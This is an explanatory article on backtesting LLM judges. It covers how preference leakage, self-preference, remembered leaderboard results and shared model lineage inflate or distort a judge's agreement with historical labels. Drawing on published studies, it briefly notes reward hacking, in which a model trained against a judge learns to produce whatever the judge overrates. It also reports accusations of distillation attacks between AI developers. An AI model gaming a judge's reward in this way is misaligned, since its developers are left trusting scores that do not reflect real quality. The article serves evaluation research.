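# Backtesting an LLM judge that has already seen the models, outputs or leaderboards

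## What a judge backtest measures and how earlier exposure distorts it

An LLM judge is a large language model, or a reward model (a model that outputs a single number for how good an answer is), that scores other models' answers or picks the better of two. Developers use judges because human experts are slow and expensive. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, one comparison took an expert over an hour on average (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). A backtest checks whether a judge is reliable by running it on old comparisons and counting how often it picks the side that won. The models whose outputs it ranks are called the compared models. The count is misleading if the judge's training has already exposed it to those models, their outputs or their results.

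### Judges, labels and agreement

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judging and described its main formats. In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In scored judging, it grades one answer at a time, and models are compared by their grades. Pairwise judging picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Scored judging needs fewer judgments when there are many models, but its results are more likely to shift when the judge is replaced. Because judges often favour whichever answer comes first, Zheng and colleagues had every pair judged in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

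The historical label is the recorded outcome of a past comparison. It may be a vote on a public site such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots the same question and choose between the replies. It may also be an expert's verdict or the winner of an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product. Sometimes it is only the checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) that a team decided to keep.

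Agreement is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the recorded winner, and it depends heavily on how ties and order-dependent verdicts are counted. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when they excluded ties, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. When they included ties and order-dependent verdicts, those figures fell to 66% and 63%. Agreement between humans is the sensible yardstick, since no judge can agree with every rater when the raters disagree with each other. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

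Teams backtest a judge because they want to use it on something new. One use is choosing between candidate models or product versions. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends running judges on data from past A/B tests and checking whether the version the judge preferred did better with users. Only about 12% of Spotify's A/B tests end in a shipped positive result, so a judge that could screen out poor candidates beforehand would save many experiments. The other use is as a training reward. Errors do more harm there, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates, while a bad verdict in selection leads to only one bad choice. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports this worry, usually called reward hacking, from a company that builds AI coaching for workplaces.

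Both uses extrapolate from old comparisons to new ones, which is uncertain even for a judge with no prior exposure. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* argues that when model predictions are calibrated on past experiments, nobody can verify that the necessary conditions hold for a new treatment, and they become less plausible the more it differs from the old ones. Dietz and colleagues raise the same objection to checks that use only the systems of an earlier era. Rankings of the compared systems can also fail to carry over. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that, in a competition with 149 teams, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 on a planning track and −0.13 on an execution track. The second figure covers just 13 entries, and they treat it as only suggestive.

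A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which systems are compared. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two models widened, so a backtest full of lopsided pairs makes any judge look better. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) cites a similar result by Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz for search systems. The rank correlation between manual and automatic assessment was 0.89 over 75 systems but only 0.51 for the top 20, which are the ones a developer has to choose between.

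Some labels can be predicted without judging quality. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that used only the surface form of the answers. These reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets, including 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, so a judge that scores 70% on such a set may have shown very little ability to assess quality. Reducing ratings to a single label also causes problems when raters disagree for good reasons. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) showed that validation against such labels can select a judge that performs as much as 34% worse than one chosen by other methods.

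### Routes of leakage

Leakage is any effect of earlier exposure to the models, outputs or results on the judge's verdict. It is separate from the problems above, because a backtest with hard pairs and carefully made labels can still have it.

Shared training text is the least visible route. Developers routinely train one model on text that another has written. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call the writer of that text the generator and the model that learns from it the student, and they ask what happens when the generator is related to the judge. Relatedness can mean that the generator and the judge are the same model, that one descends from the other (by further training, or by training on the other's output), or that they belong to one family, such as two versions of GPT. Preference leakage occurs when the student's expected score from a related judge exceeds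 its expected score from an unrelated judge of comparable ability:

E[score from J, where J is related to the generator] > E[score from J′, where J′ is not]

The student picks up habits of style, format and wording from the generator, and the judge scores those habits highly because they resemble its own. This can happen without any published results and even if the judge has never seen the student. In the main experiments of Li and colleagues, the average effect ranged from about zero to 28% on their own scale, depending on the pair of models. The direct version of the problem is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs by others. A weaker version is same-family lift, the advantage a model gets from a judge of its own family. This lift does not always appear. *QEDBENCH* (2026) estimated it at close to zero for grading university-level mathematical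 proofs, after controlling for quality as rated by human experts.

Exposure to published results is a more familiar danger. Zheng and colleagues released 3,000 expert votes and 30,000 conversations with human preferences, so a judge with a later training cutoff (the date after which no text entered its training data) may have been trained on the labels that an MT-Bench backtest uses. Dietz and colleagues warn that memorised test collections create a "misleading appearance of alignment" between the judge and humans.

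Earlier exposure can give a judge information as specific as an individual vote on a particular pair of answers, or as general as the fact that one model ranked above another on a leaderboard. The ranking helps the judge only if something in its input reveals which model wrote which answer.

Keeping later results out of the judge's prompt does not prevent exposure through training. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that proposes product strategies under temporal isolation, meaning that for each past experiment the agent may consult only records that existed beforehand. The paper reports a correlation of 0.668 between the overall score from an external judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and real A/B outcomes. Temporal isolation limits what the agent can look up, but it does not affect what the judge learned in training. That hardly matters for a company's unpublished experiments, but it matters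 a great deal for a public leaderboard.

A model's style can reveal which outputs it wrote even when its name is removed. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model identifiers from the filenames in GDPval but acknowledged that graders could still have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Recognizing a model doesn't by itself change a judge's verdict, but it allows the verdict to be influenced by what the judge associates with that model, such as a remembered ranking or a preference for the judge's own outputs.

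A judge can also favour distinctive traits in a model's writing without being able to identify the model. When Li and colleagues asked judges to pick out text by their own student models, the judges performed at about chance level, yet they still favoured those students. A small classifier trained to tell three students apart did so with 82.4% accuracy. Asking a judge whether it knows who wrote a text is therefore a poor test for leakage.

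### When a related judge made the label

The label is often not independent of the judge. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes the common benchmarks for judges as collections in which humans or GPT-4 preferred one response to another. If GPT-4 supplied the label and the judge under test is a GPT model, or was trained on GPT-4's verdicts, agreement measures how similar two related models are. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) explains that agreement alone does not reveal its cause. Two models may agree because each reasoned its way to the answer, because both saw the same contaminated benchmark, or because shared training gave them a common way of deciding.

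The inflation can be very large. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested whether a judge could predict from screenshots which version of a web page had won a real A/B test. The study, by the company Squoosh, uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures agreement beyond chance, where chance is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept its own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with one another at κ between 0.74 and 0.88, but each agreed with the actual outcomes at only about 0.2. A backtest that used one judge's verdicts as the labels for another would have looked excellent, even though both judges are close to useless at the task.

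Earlier exposure can distort human labels too. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who see a model's answer first tend to conform to it, even when it is plainly wrong. In the MT-Bench study, experts who had disagreed with GPT-4 were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases after seeing its reasoning. A label that a person settles after reading a judge's verdict partly reflects that verdict. Dooskin suspects a subtler form of the problem, in which the judge and the agency behind the A/B catalogue share the same folk wisdom about web design. Of the winners recorded in the catalogue, 44% came from tests without a statistically significant result, and the judge agreed slightly better with the full set (κ = 0.141) than with the significant results alone (0.108). His reading is plausible, but the confidence intervals overlap so heavily that the comparison is only weak evidence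 for it.

A team can create this circularity without intending to. If it kept a checkpoint because an earlier version of the judge scored it highly, then treating the kept checkpoint as the right answer tests the judge against its own earlier verdict. The same thing happens when the compared systems were built with the judge's help. Dietz and colleagues demonstrated this on 60 entries to TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign for search systems. They re-sorted each system's results with Umbrela, an LLM judge of relevance, and then evaluated the systems twice, once with Umbrela and once with human assessors. Before the re-sorting, Umbrela and the humans disagreed on which of two systems was better in about 8% of pairs. Afterwards, they disagreed in 18%. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's labels but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human labels. Evaluating with Umbrela's labels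 alone would have hidden the problem.

### Remembered results and favouritism in numbers

Take an invented judge that is right on 70% of unfamiliar comparisons. For 40% of the backtest it recalls a published result, and what it recalls matches the label 95% of the time. Its agreement is

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.38 + 0.42 = 80%.

The judge's agreement with the labels in the backtest is m·r + (1 − m)·q, where m is the share of comparisons it remembers, r is how often its memory matches the label, and q is its skill without memory. Memory inflates agreement by m(r − q), which here is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percentage points. On models released after the judge's training cutoff, m is zero, and agreement drops to 70% if the new comparisons are as hard as the old ones. The 80% backtest score can't distinguish this judge from one that is right 80% of the time without memory. A judge with no memory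 and a skill of 75% would score lower than this one in the backtest but higher on every new model.

Now take a judge with no memory of results that is otherwise right 70% of the time but leans 10 points towards model A. When A is the recorded winner, the lean helps and the judge is right 80% of the time. When A is the recorded loser, it is right 60% of the time. If A won 8 of 10 past comparisons, agreement is

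0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 76%,

and if A won 2 of 10, it is

0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 64%.

If p is the share of comparisons that A won and b is the judge's lean toward A, agreement is q + b(2p − 1), where q is the 70% agreement of an impartial judge. At p = 0.5 the second term is zero, so agreement is exactly 70% even though the lean affects every comparison.

Remembering a result pulls the judge's verdict towards the recorded winner, whichever model that was, so it can only inflate agreement as long as memory is more reliable than the judge's own skill. Favouritism pulls the verdict towards the same model whether it won or lost, so whether agreement rises or falls depends on the historical record. The two can overlap. A judge that remembers only that model A topped a leaderboard, and recognises A's style, will lean towards A even in the comparisons A lost. This favouritism comes from memory,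 and it usually raises agreement because a model at the top of a leaderboard has won most of its comparisons.

In Dooskin's data, the new version of the page won 257 of the 337 decided tests, so always picking the new version scores 76% without examining either version. In a held-out sample, the new version won 31 of the 33 tests on which the judge's repeated votes were unanimous. The judge chose the old version in six of these tests, was wrong each time, and missed both of the old version's real wins. It scored 75.8%, compared with 93.9% for always picking the new version, and its kappa was −0.100.

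Favouritism may have lowered the grader's agreement with experts in GDPval. The grader, which OpenAI built on GPT-5, agreed less with experts on the more capable OpenAI models. Each comparison was between a model's work and a human professional's, and experts rated even the best model's work as good as or better than the human's only 47.6% of the time. A bias towards OpenAI's models would therefore often have led the grader to prefer the work experts rated worse. Difficulty could also explain the lower agreement, because weaker models' work is easier to tell from a professional's, which by itself makes agreement on those models higher.

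When the judge scores new models, its memory of old results no longer applies, so the harm is that the team trusted the judge more than it should have. A bias towards A's style, however, carries over to A's successor and to any new model trained on A's output, where it can determine which model the team picks.

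## What happens when judge and compared model share training text

Preference leakage is the extra score a student model gets from a judge related to the model that generated its training text. Li and colleagues (ICLR 2026) provide the most detailed measurement of it. They trained students on text from three models, had the same three models judge the students, and measured how far the verdicts moved. But their score also counts ordinary differences in preference between judges.

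### The main experiment

In the main experiment, the generator and judge were the same model, the closest kind of relatedness. Later tests covered inheritance, where one model descends from the other, and models from the same family, which usually share an architecture and much of their early training data.

To isolate the effect, Li and colleagues needed student models that differed only in the teacher model whose answers they were trained on. They drew 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answer them. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They used pre-trained versions that had not yet been tuned to follow instructions, because the instruction-tuned releases might already have been trained on another model's output.

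The students answered the 500 difficult questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that reduces the advantage of longer answers. The three generators then acted as judges and compared the students in pairs.

### The preference leakage score

Call two students i and j, and give their teachers the same letters. WR(i, j) is the win rate of student i against student j when teacher j is the judge. The preference leakage score is

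PLS(i, j) = ½ · [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ],

where AVG(i, j) = ½ · [ WR(i, i) + WR(i, j) ] is student i's average win rate under the two judges. Each half of the formula shows how far a student's win rate under its own teacher lies above that average, as a fraction of the average.

Suppose two equally good students each win 61.8% of comparisons when their own teacher is the judge and 38.2% when the other's teacher is. Each student's average win rate is 50%. Its win rate with its own teacher is 11.8 points higher, and dividing 11.8 by 50 gives a score of 23.6%.

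Real results are less symmetrical. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o's Mistral student beat Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged but in only 36.8% when Gemini judged, so the choice of judge decided which student won. The GPT-4o student's win rate averages 45.95% across the two judges, and it gains 9.15 points when GPT-4o judges, or 19.9% of that average. Gemini's student also gains 9.15 points when Gemini judges, but its average is 54.05%, so its relative gain is 16.9%. The score is the mean of the two relative gains, 18.4%.

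When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to

PLS = d / [4m(1 − m)],

where d is the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student and m is the mean of those win rates. For evenly matched students the denominator is 1, and the score is simply the gap in percentage points. For unequal students it is larger than the gap: with m at 20%, a 10-point gap gives a score of 15.6%.

A score of 23.6% therefore combines two judges' leans toward their own students, and isn't the share of verdicts that are wrong. If the leans are equal, each judge favours its own student by 11.8 points. For a judge that is otherwise right 70% of the time, that lean raises agreement in the backtest to 77.1% if the related student won 8 of its 10 past comparisons, and lowers it to 62.9% if the student won 2 of 10.

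### Large effects for some pairs and none for others

The scores vary widely with the pair of teachers.

| Teachers, also the judges | Student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral-7B | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral-7B | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
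| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen-2.5-14B | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | Mistral-7B | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini. Li and colleagues checked the Arena-Hard results with a bootstrap test, which recalculates the score on thousands of random resamples of the questions. Scores for the pairs with Gemini were reliably above zero, while those for GPT-4o with LLaMA were indistinguishable from zero for both students.

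A small human check had a similar result. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, with an average agreement of 78.6%. Measured against their majority votes, Gemini favoured its own students the most, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA. Li and colleagues suggest that a generator with a more distinctive style gives its students more to copy, and so the judge has more to recognise.

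A fixed lean for each judge doesn't explain all the results, however. In further tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the second teacher and judge, the average score for Mistral students was 11.8% when Claude was paired with Gemini, 10.4% with GPT-4o and −3.5% with LLaMA. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude lowered the score by about 12 points, or half, in the pair with Gemini, but by only about 3 points in the pair with LLaMA. If each judge had one fixed lean, the two falls would be about equal. The effect depends on how the two teachers differ, so a figure for one pair can't be applied to another.

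For the same reason, a score near zero doesn't show that a judge is unbiased. If GPT-4o and LLaMA favour similar writing, each may rate the other's student as highly as its own, and the score will be zero. Both could still favour these students over a model with a different background, and a backtest may include that comparison.

The scores also depend on details of the test. When Li and colleagues reworded the judges' instructions, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard and fell from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval. With Chinese training data and questions, and Qwen-3-8B as the student, the same pair of teachers scored 51.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 33.9% in English, and 12.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 17.4% in English. The direction of the effect stayed the same for this pair in all of these tests.

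Smaller students generally produced higher scores. In the LLaMA-3 family, the average fell from 26.8% at one billion parameters to 23.4% at eight billion. Li and colleagues attribute this to small models learning mostly the surface features that recur in their training text, such as formatting. The trend is slight and uneven, and the largest student had only 14 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of what would happen with frontier models.

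### Closer and more distant links

To save money, Li and colleagues ran their tests of relatedness, data mixing and training method only on Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. That pair had the highest average score of the three main Mistral pairs, so the figures below come from a susceptible case.

| Link between generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
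| Inheritance, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The inheritance test used new answers from the Mistral students to train a fresh copy of Mistral, and GPT-4o and Gemini judged this second generation. The leakage was almost as large as in the first generation, and reusing the earlier training prompts made little difference. A team that knows only a model's immediate teacher can therefore miss the model's link to the judge, which is one reason to keep records of its full lineage.

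In the family tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash were still the generators, but related models were the judges. The score was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are from the same series, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in architecture and training data. Another possible cause is that the older models are weaker judges, since more random verdicts leave less room for a gap between judges, whatever their biases. The large difference between using the same model and using a related one is convincing, but the difference between 8.9% and 2.8% is smaller than the change caused by rewording the instructions on Arena-Hard.

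### How much of the text, and what kind of training

Developers seldom train a model on one generator's text alone, so Li and colleagues varied the generator's share of a 30,000-example training set between 10% and 70%, filling the rest with human-written answers or with text from many other models. The score rose with the share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. The 23.6% from training on one generator's text alone is therefore probably too high for a model trained on a mixture, but even a small share of related text may still bias the verdict.

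How the student learned from the generator made an even larger difference. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student to imitate the generator's answers, gave the 23.6%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred of two answers more likely, gave 5.2%. In-context learning, which puts four of the generator's answers in the student's prompt without changing its weights, gave −2.7%.

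In the DPO test, the students first learned from human-written examples, and the generators then only picked the better of two responses. The students never imitated the generators' answers at this stage, so the whole drop shouldn't be attributed to the DPO algorithm itself. The comparison suggests that students pick up more of a model's style by copying its text than by learning from its choices between responses.

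Teams that use a judge as a training reward and then evaluate the result with the same judge could see a bias well above the 5.2% found in the DPO test. In both cases the model learns from the judge's verdicts, but the DPO test used one round of training on a fixed set of pairs, while prolonged reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model towards whatever the judge rewards.

Leakage also depends on the type of question. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the benchmark questions into categories and found the least leakage in mathematics, where answers are usually right or wrong, and more in programming and writing. They also sorted the reasons judges gave for their verdicts and found less leakage when the reason was completeness than when it was fairness, which is more a matter of opinion. QEDBENCH found almost no same-family lift in the grading of mathematical proofs, which fits this pattern.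 A judge that passes a mostly mathematical backtest may still strongly favor related models when it compares essays or chat replies.

### Taste, quality and the missing ground truth

Preference leakage is defined as an inflated score, which implies that there is a correct one. The preference leakage score measures only how far two judges disagree about the same student models, without comparing either judge's scores with correct ones.

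Suppose judge i gives its own student a win rate of 70%, while judge j gives that student 50%. The score is 20.8% regardless of how often human readers would prefer the student. But only judge j is wrong if readers would prefer it 70% of the time, only judge i is wrong if they would prefer it 50% of the time, and each judge is off by 10 points if the figure is 60%.

Judges can also disagree because of a substantive preference. A model that rates thorough explanations highly will tend to write them, its student will learn to write them, and the model will then prefer that student's answers. This is favouritism only if thoroughness doesn't make the answers better for readers. Li and colleagues define leakage to cover only irrelevant features such as style, format and wording, but their formula includes every difference between the judges. They defend this by arguing that human labels would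 have added noise to a controlled measurement. In a separate test, they also showed that rewriting answers to remove stylistic cues lowers the scores of the most affected pairs, so at least part of the effect is superficial.

The score does avoid confusing favouritism with recognition of a better model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studied preferences within model families by having a panel of open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) judge one another. A simple row-wise measure of favouritism correlated at 0.95 with the models' estimated ability, so it mostly measured ability. Li and colleagues compare two judges on the same pair of students, so any difference in quality between the students affects both win rates and largely cancels out in the gap between them.

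Adding more judges and human labels makes it easier to tell which judge favors a related model. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measures how much more a judge prefers a related model than the human labels do, then subtracts the average of the same measure for six control judges. The result was positive for most pairs and criteria. If all the judges rate the same comparisons, the human labels cancel out, leaving the gap between one judge and the average of the six others. This still improves on comparing two judges that may both favor related models, but checking whether the preference is an error requires the judge's excess over the human labels before the subtraction. *PRIMEAPE* also concerns judges that rate their own model or family, so it supports the idea that relatedness matters but doesn't test whether training text passes the preference on to a student.

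### Leaderboards and newer judges

Li and colleagues found that AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which all used GPT-4 as the judge, included models distilled from GPT models (trained on their output). A backtest that replays those comparisons with a GPT judge is therefore likely to include models related to the judge.

The evidence that this changed real rankings is much weaker than the experiment. It comes from models that appeared on both AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, and LMArena (the successor to Chatbot Arena), which ranks models by human votes. Vicuna, an open chatbot distilled from GPT models, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena. The GPT-4 version used as the judge ranked one place higher.

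The Vicuna average comes from three models, with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, whose shifts add up to four places on a list of about 40. There is no comparison group of unrelated models of similar strength. The two leaderboards also use different questions, and human voters differ from GPT-4 in more ways than their attitude to GPT-like text. Either difference could easily shift a model by one or two places. Li and colleagues say they treated the two leaderboards as case studies because few developers document which models' outputs they trained on.

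The judges in the main experiment are also long out of date, and Gemini 1.5 was no longer available when Li and colleagues ran one of their later tests. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with current models in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 scenarios for an AI coach in dental hygiene and trained two small student models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the students' answers to 200 further scenarios on seven criteria. If the Claude judge favoured students trained on Claude text, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the amount of that text increased.

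The changes did not consistently go in the predicted direction. For correctness, Claude's lead over GPT grew from 0.059 to 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the Qwen student, but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 for the Granite student. Of 14 such changes, three clearly went in the predicted direction and six clearly went in the opposite direction. No criterion showed the predicted change in both students. A second check, which used Google's Gemma-4-31B as the neutral control, found no favouritism by the Qwen or Granite judge towards students built on its own model family.

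This result is mildly reassuring, but the test could easily have missed the effect. Even the smallest training set consisted entirely of Claude's writing, so a student could have learned most of the style from the first thousand examples. Li and colleagues ran a more sensitive test by varying the share of related text. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-6.1 Sol is an imperfect control, because its scores often differed from those of the other judges. They also trained each student only once, and no dental expert graded the answers. It is still unclear whether today's judges leak less than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did.

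### When the judge learned from a compared model

In Li and colleagues' inheritance test, the students descended from the judge. In many backtests, the judge descends from one of the compared models instead. A team that wants a cheap judge trains a small model on a strong model's verdicts, then uses the small model to judge comparisons that include the strong one.

The most direct evidence on this case comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a judge on verdicts and written feedback from GPT-4, and trained other versions on verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested for favouritism on pairs from the OffsetBias dataset in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer, after being told to stray from the topic, make factual errors or leave things out. A judge that favours GPT-4's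 style will get these pairs wrong. The table shows each judge's accuracy on them and on two ordinary sets of human preferences.

| Source of the judge's training verdicts | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | Pairs where GPT-4's answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5% | 56.5% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.5% | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4 | 70.0% | 58.3% | 18.2% |

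Training Mistral on GPT-4's verdicts made it a much better judge by the usual measure, but much worse at judging comparisons that GPT-4 should have lost. A backtest on MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena would have shown only the improvement. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the MT-Bench set, so a judge biased towards it would usually have agreed with the human label.

Judges learn the bias from the written feedback they are trained on as well as from the verdicts. Liu and colleagues repeated the training using only examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had reached the same verdict, so the two trained judges differed only in the feedback they had learned from. The judge that learned from GPT-4 still did worse on the OffsetBias pairs, by 5.0 points with one training set and 7.3 with another. In some training examples, GPT-4's feedback praised depth and extensive citation, and the trained judges went on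 to reward such features in answers that missed the question.

Some of this may come from judges favoring polished text in general, rather than GPT-4's text in particular. Every judge in the table scored below 50% on the OffsetBias pairs, including the one not trained to judge. A fairer test would add matching pairs in which Qwen or GPT-3.5 wrote the polished but worse answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 was the only main teacher they studied, so the size of the effect is unknown for judges that learn from Claude or DeepSeek.

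A judge can also start from a compared model's weights, since developers usually build reward models by further training an existing language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen and found that each group ranked the output of its own base model, or of that model's lineage, higher than the other groups did. This preference was slight but statistically significant. Every group ranked the same answers, so differences in answer quality don't explain it.

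Neither study covers a judge that has absorbed a compared model's ordinary answers in its general training text. This is the most likely form of exposure for a general-purpose judge, and there is little direct evidence on how strong a preference it creates. Li and colleagues' data-mixing results suggest that even a small share of a generator's text in the training mix can affect how a student model writes, but nobody has shown that the same share changes how a judge scores.

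## Choosing judges from outside the compared families

An outside judge has no known relation to any of the compared models. To find one, a team needs a record of where each model came from, but developers leave much of that history unpublished.

### The lineage record

For each judge and compared model, the team records the base model, fine-tuning data, any known teachers, family, release date and training cutoff. It then marks each judge-model pair as related if at least one link is documented, unrelated if the documentation is complete enough to rule out a link in either direction, and unknown otherwise. A pair stays unknown if the team looked for a link and found nothing but can't rule one out.

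The table shows the record for an invented backtest with two compared models and three candidate judges.

| Model | Base model | Fine-tuning data and known teachers | Family | Released | Cutoff | Link to A | Link to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared model A | Mistral-7B | 30,000 answers by GPT-4o | Mistral | Mar 2025 | Jan 2025 | – | – |
| Compared model B | Built in-house from scratch | Licensed text and human-written answers, all from before 2022 | None | May 2025 | Dec 2021 | – | – |
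| Judge 1 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | GPT | Aug 2025 | Jun 2024 | Related | Unrelated |
| Judge 2 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Gemma | Mar 2025 | Aug 2024 | Unknown | Unrelated |
| Judge 3 | Mistral-7B | Human votes on B's answers | Mistral | Jul 2025 | Jun 2025 | Related | Related |

Judge 1 is related to A because A learned from a GPT model. It is unrelated to B because B's training text is older than any GPT chat model and the judge's training cutoff is earlier than B's release, so neither can have learned from the other. Judge 3 is the in-house reward model, and the team knows its history best, but it shares A's base model and learned from votes on B's answers. That leaves Judge 2 as the only outside judge, though its relationship to one of the models is still unknown.

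Dates can rule out one direction of influence without any disclosure, but a published cutoff may cover only the main training run and not later fine-tuning.

A family label can't replace the other columns. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B under the DeepSeek family. Its name shows it is a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so it is related to judges from both families.

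### Why a different company is not enough

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both got about 22% of the questions wrong, and on those questions they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models, so a team that relied on company names to choose a judge would have treated them as independent.

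Such links can arise when one company distills another's models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in early 2025, according to Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats*. In a February 2026 letter quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese developers now combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and preference training in multi-stage pipelines. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported on 30 September that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot.

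Three US security agencies have made the broadest claim. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that six named companies distilled models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It also alleges that Alibaba used the results to improve Qwen.

All of these accusations come from competitors or a rival government, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected them. They concern how much text the companies collected, not how much of it went into a particular model. They are a good reason to mark a pair such as Qwen and Claude as unknown instead of unrelated in the lineage record, but not to mark it as related.

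Mint describes the practice as common among American firms too, for models below the frontier and especially open-weight ones. Tom's Hardware cites a newspaper report that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot raises the possibility that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 learned from Claude's output, which would link Inkling indirectly to Claude. Such a link could matter because Li and colleagues found that leakage was almost as strong in a second generation of student models as in the first.

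Developers can also train on another model's writing without meaning to. People post chatbot answers on the web, and researchers release them in public datasets, such as the Chatbot Arena conversations. Tom's Hardware reports that some developers buy logs of other people's conversations with chatbots. Even a developer that wanted to disclose every teacher couldn't list all the models whose text it trained on in these ways.

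### What tracing methods can establish

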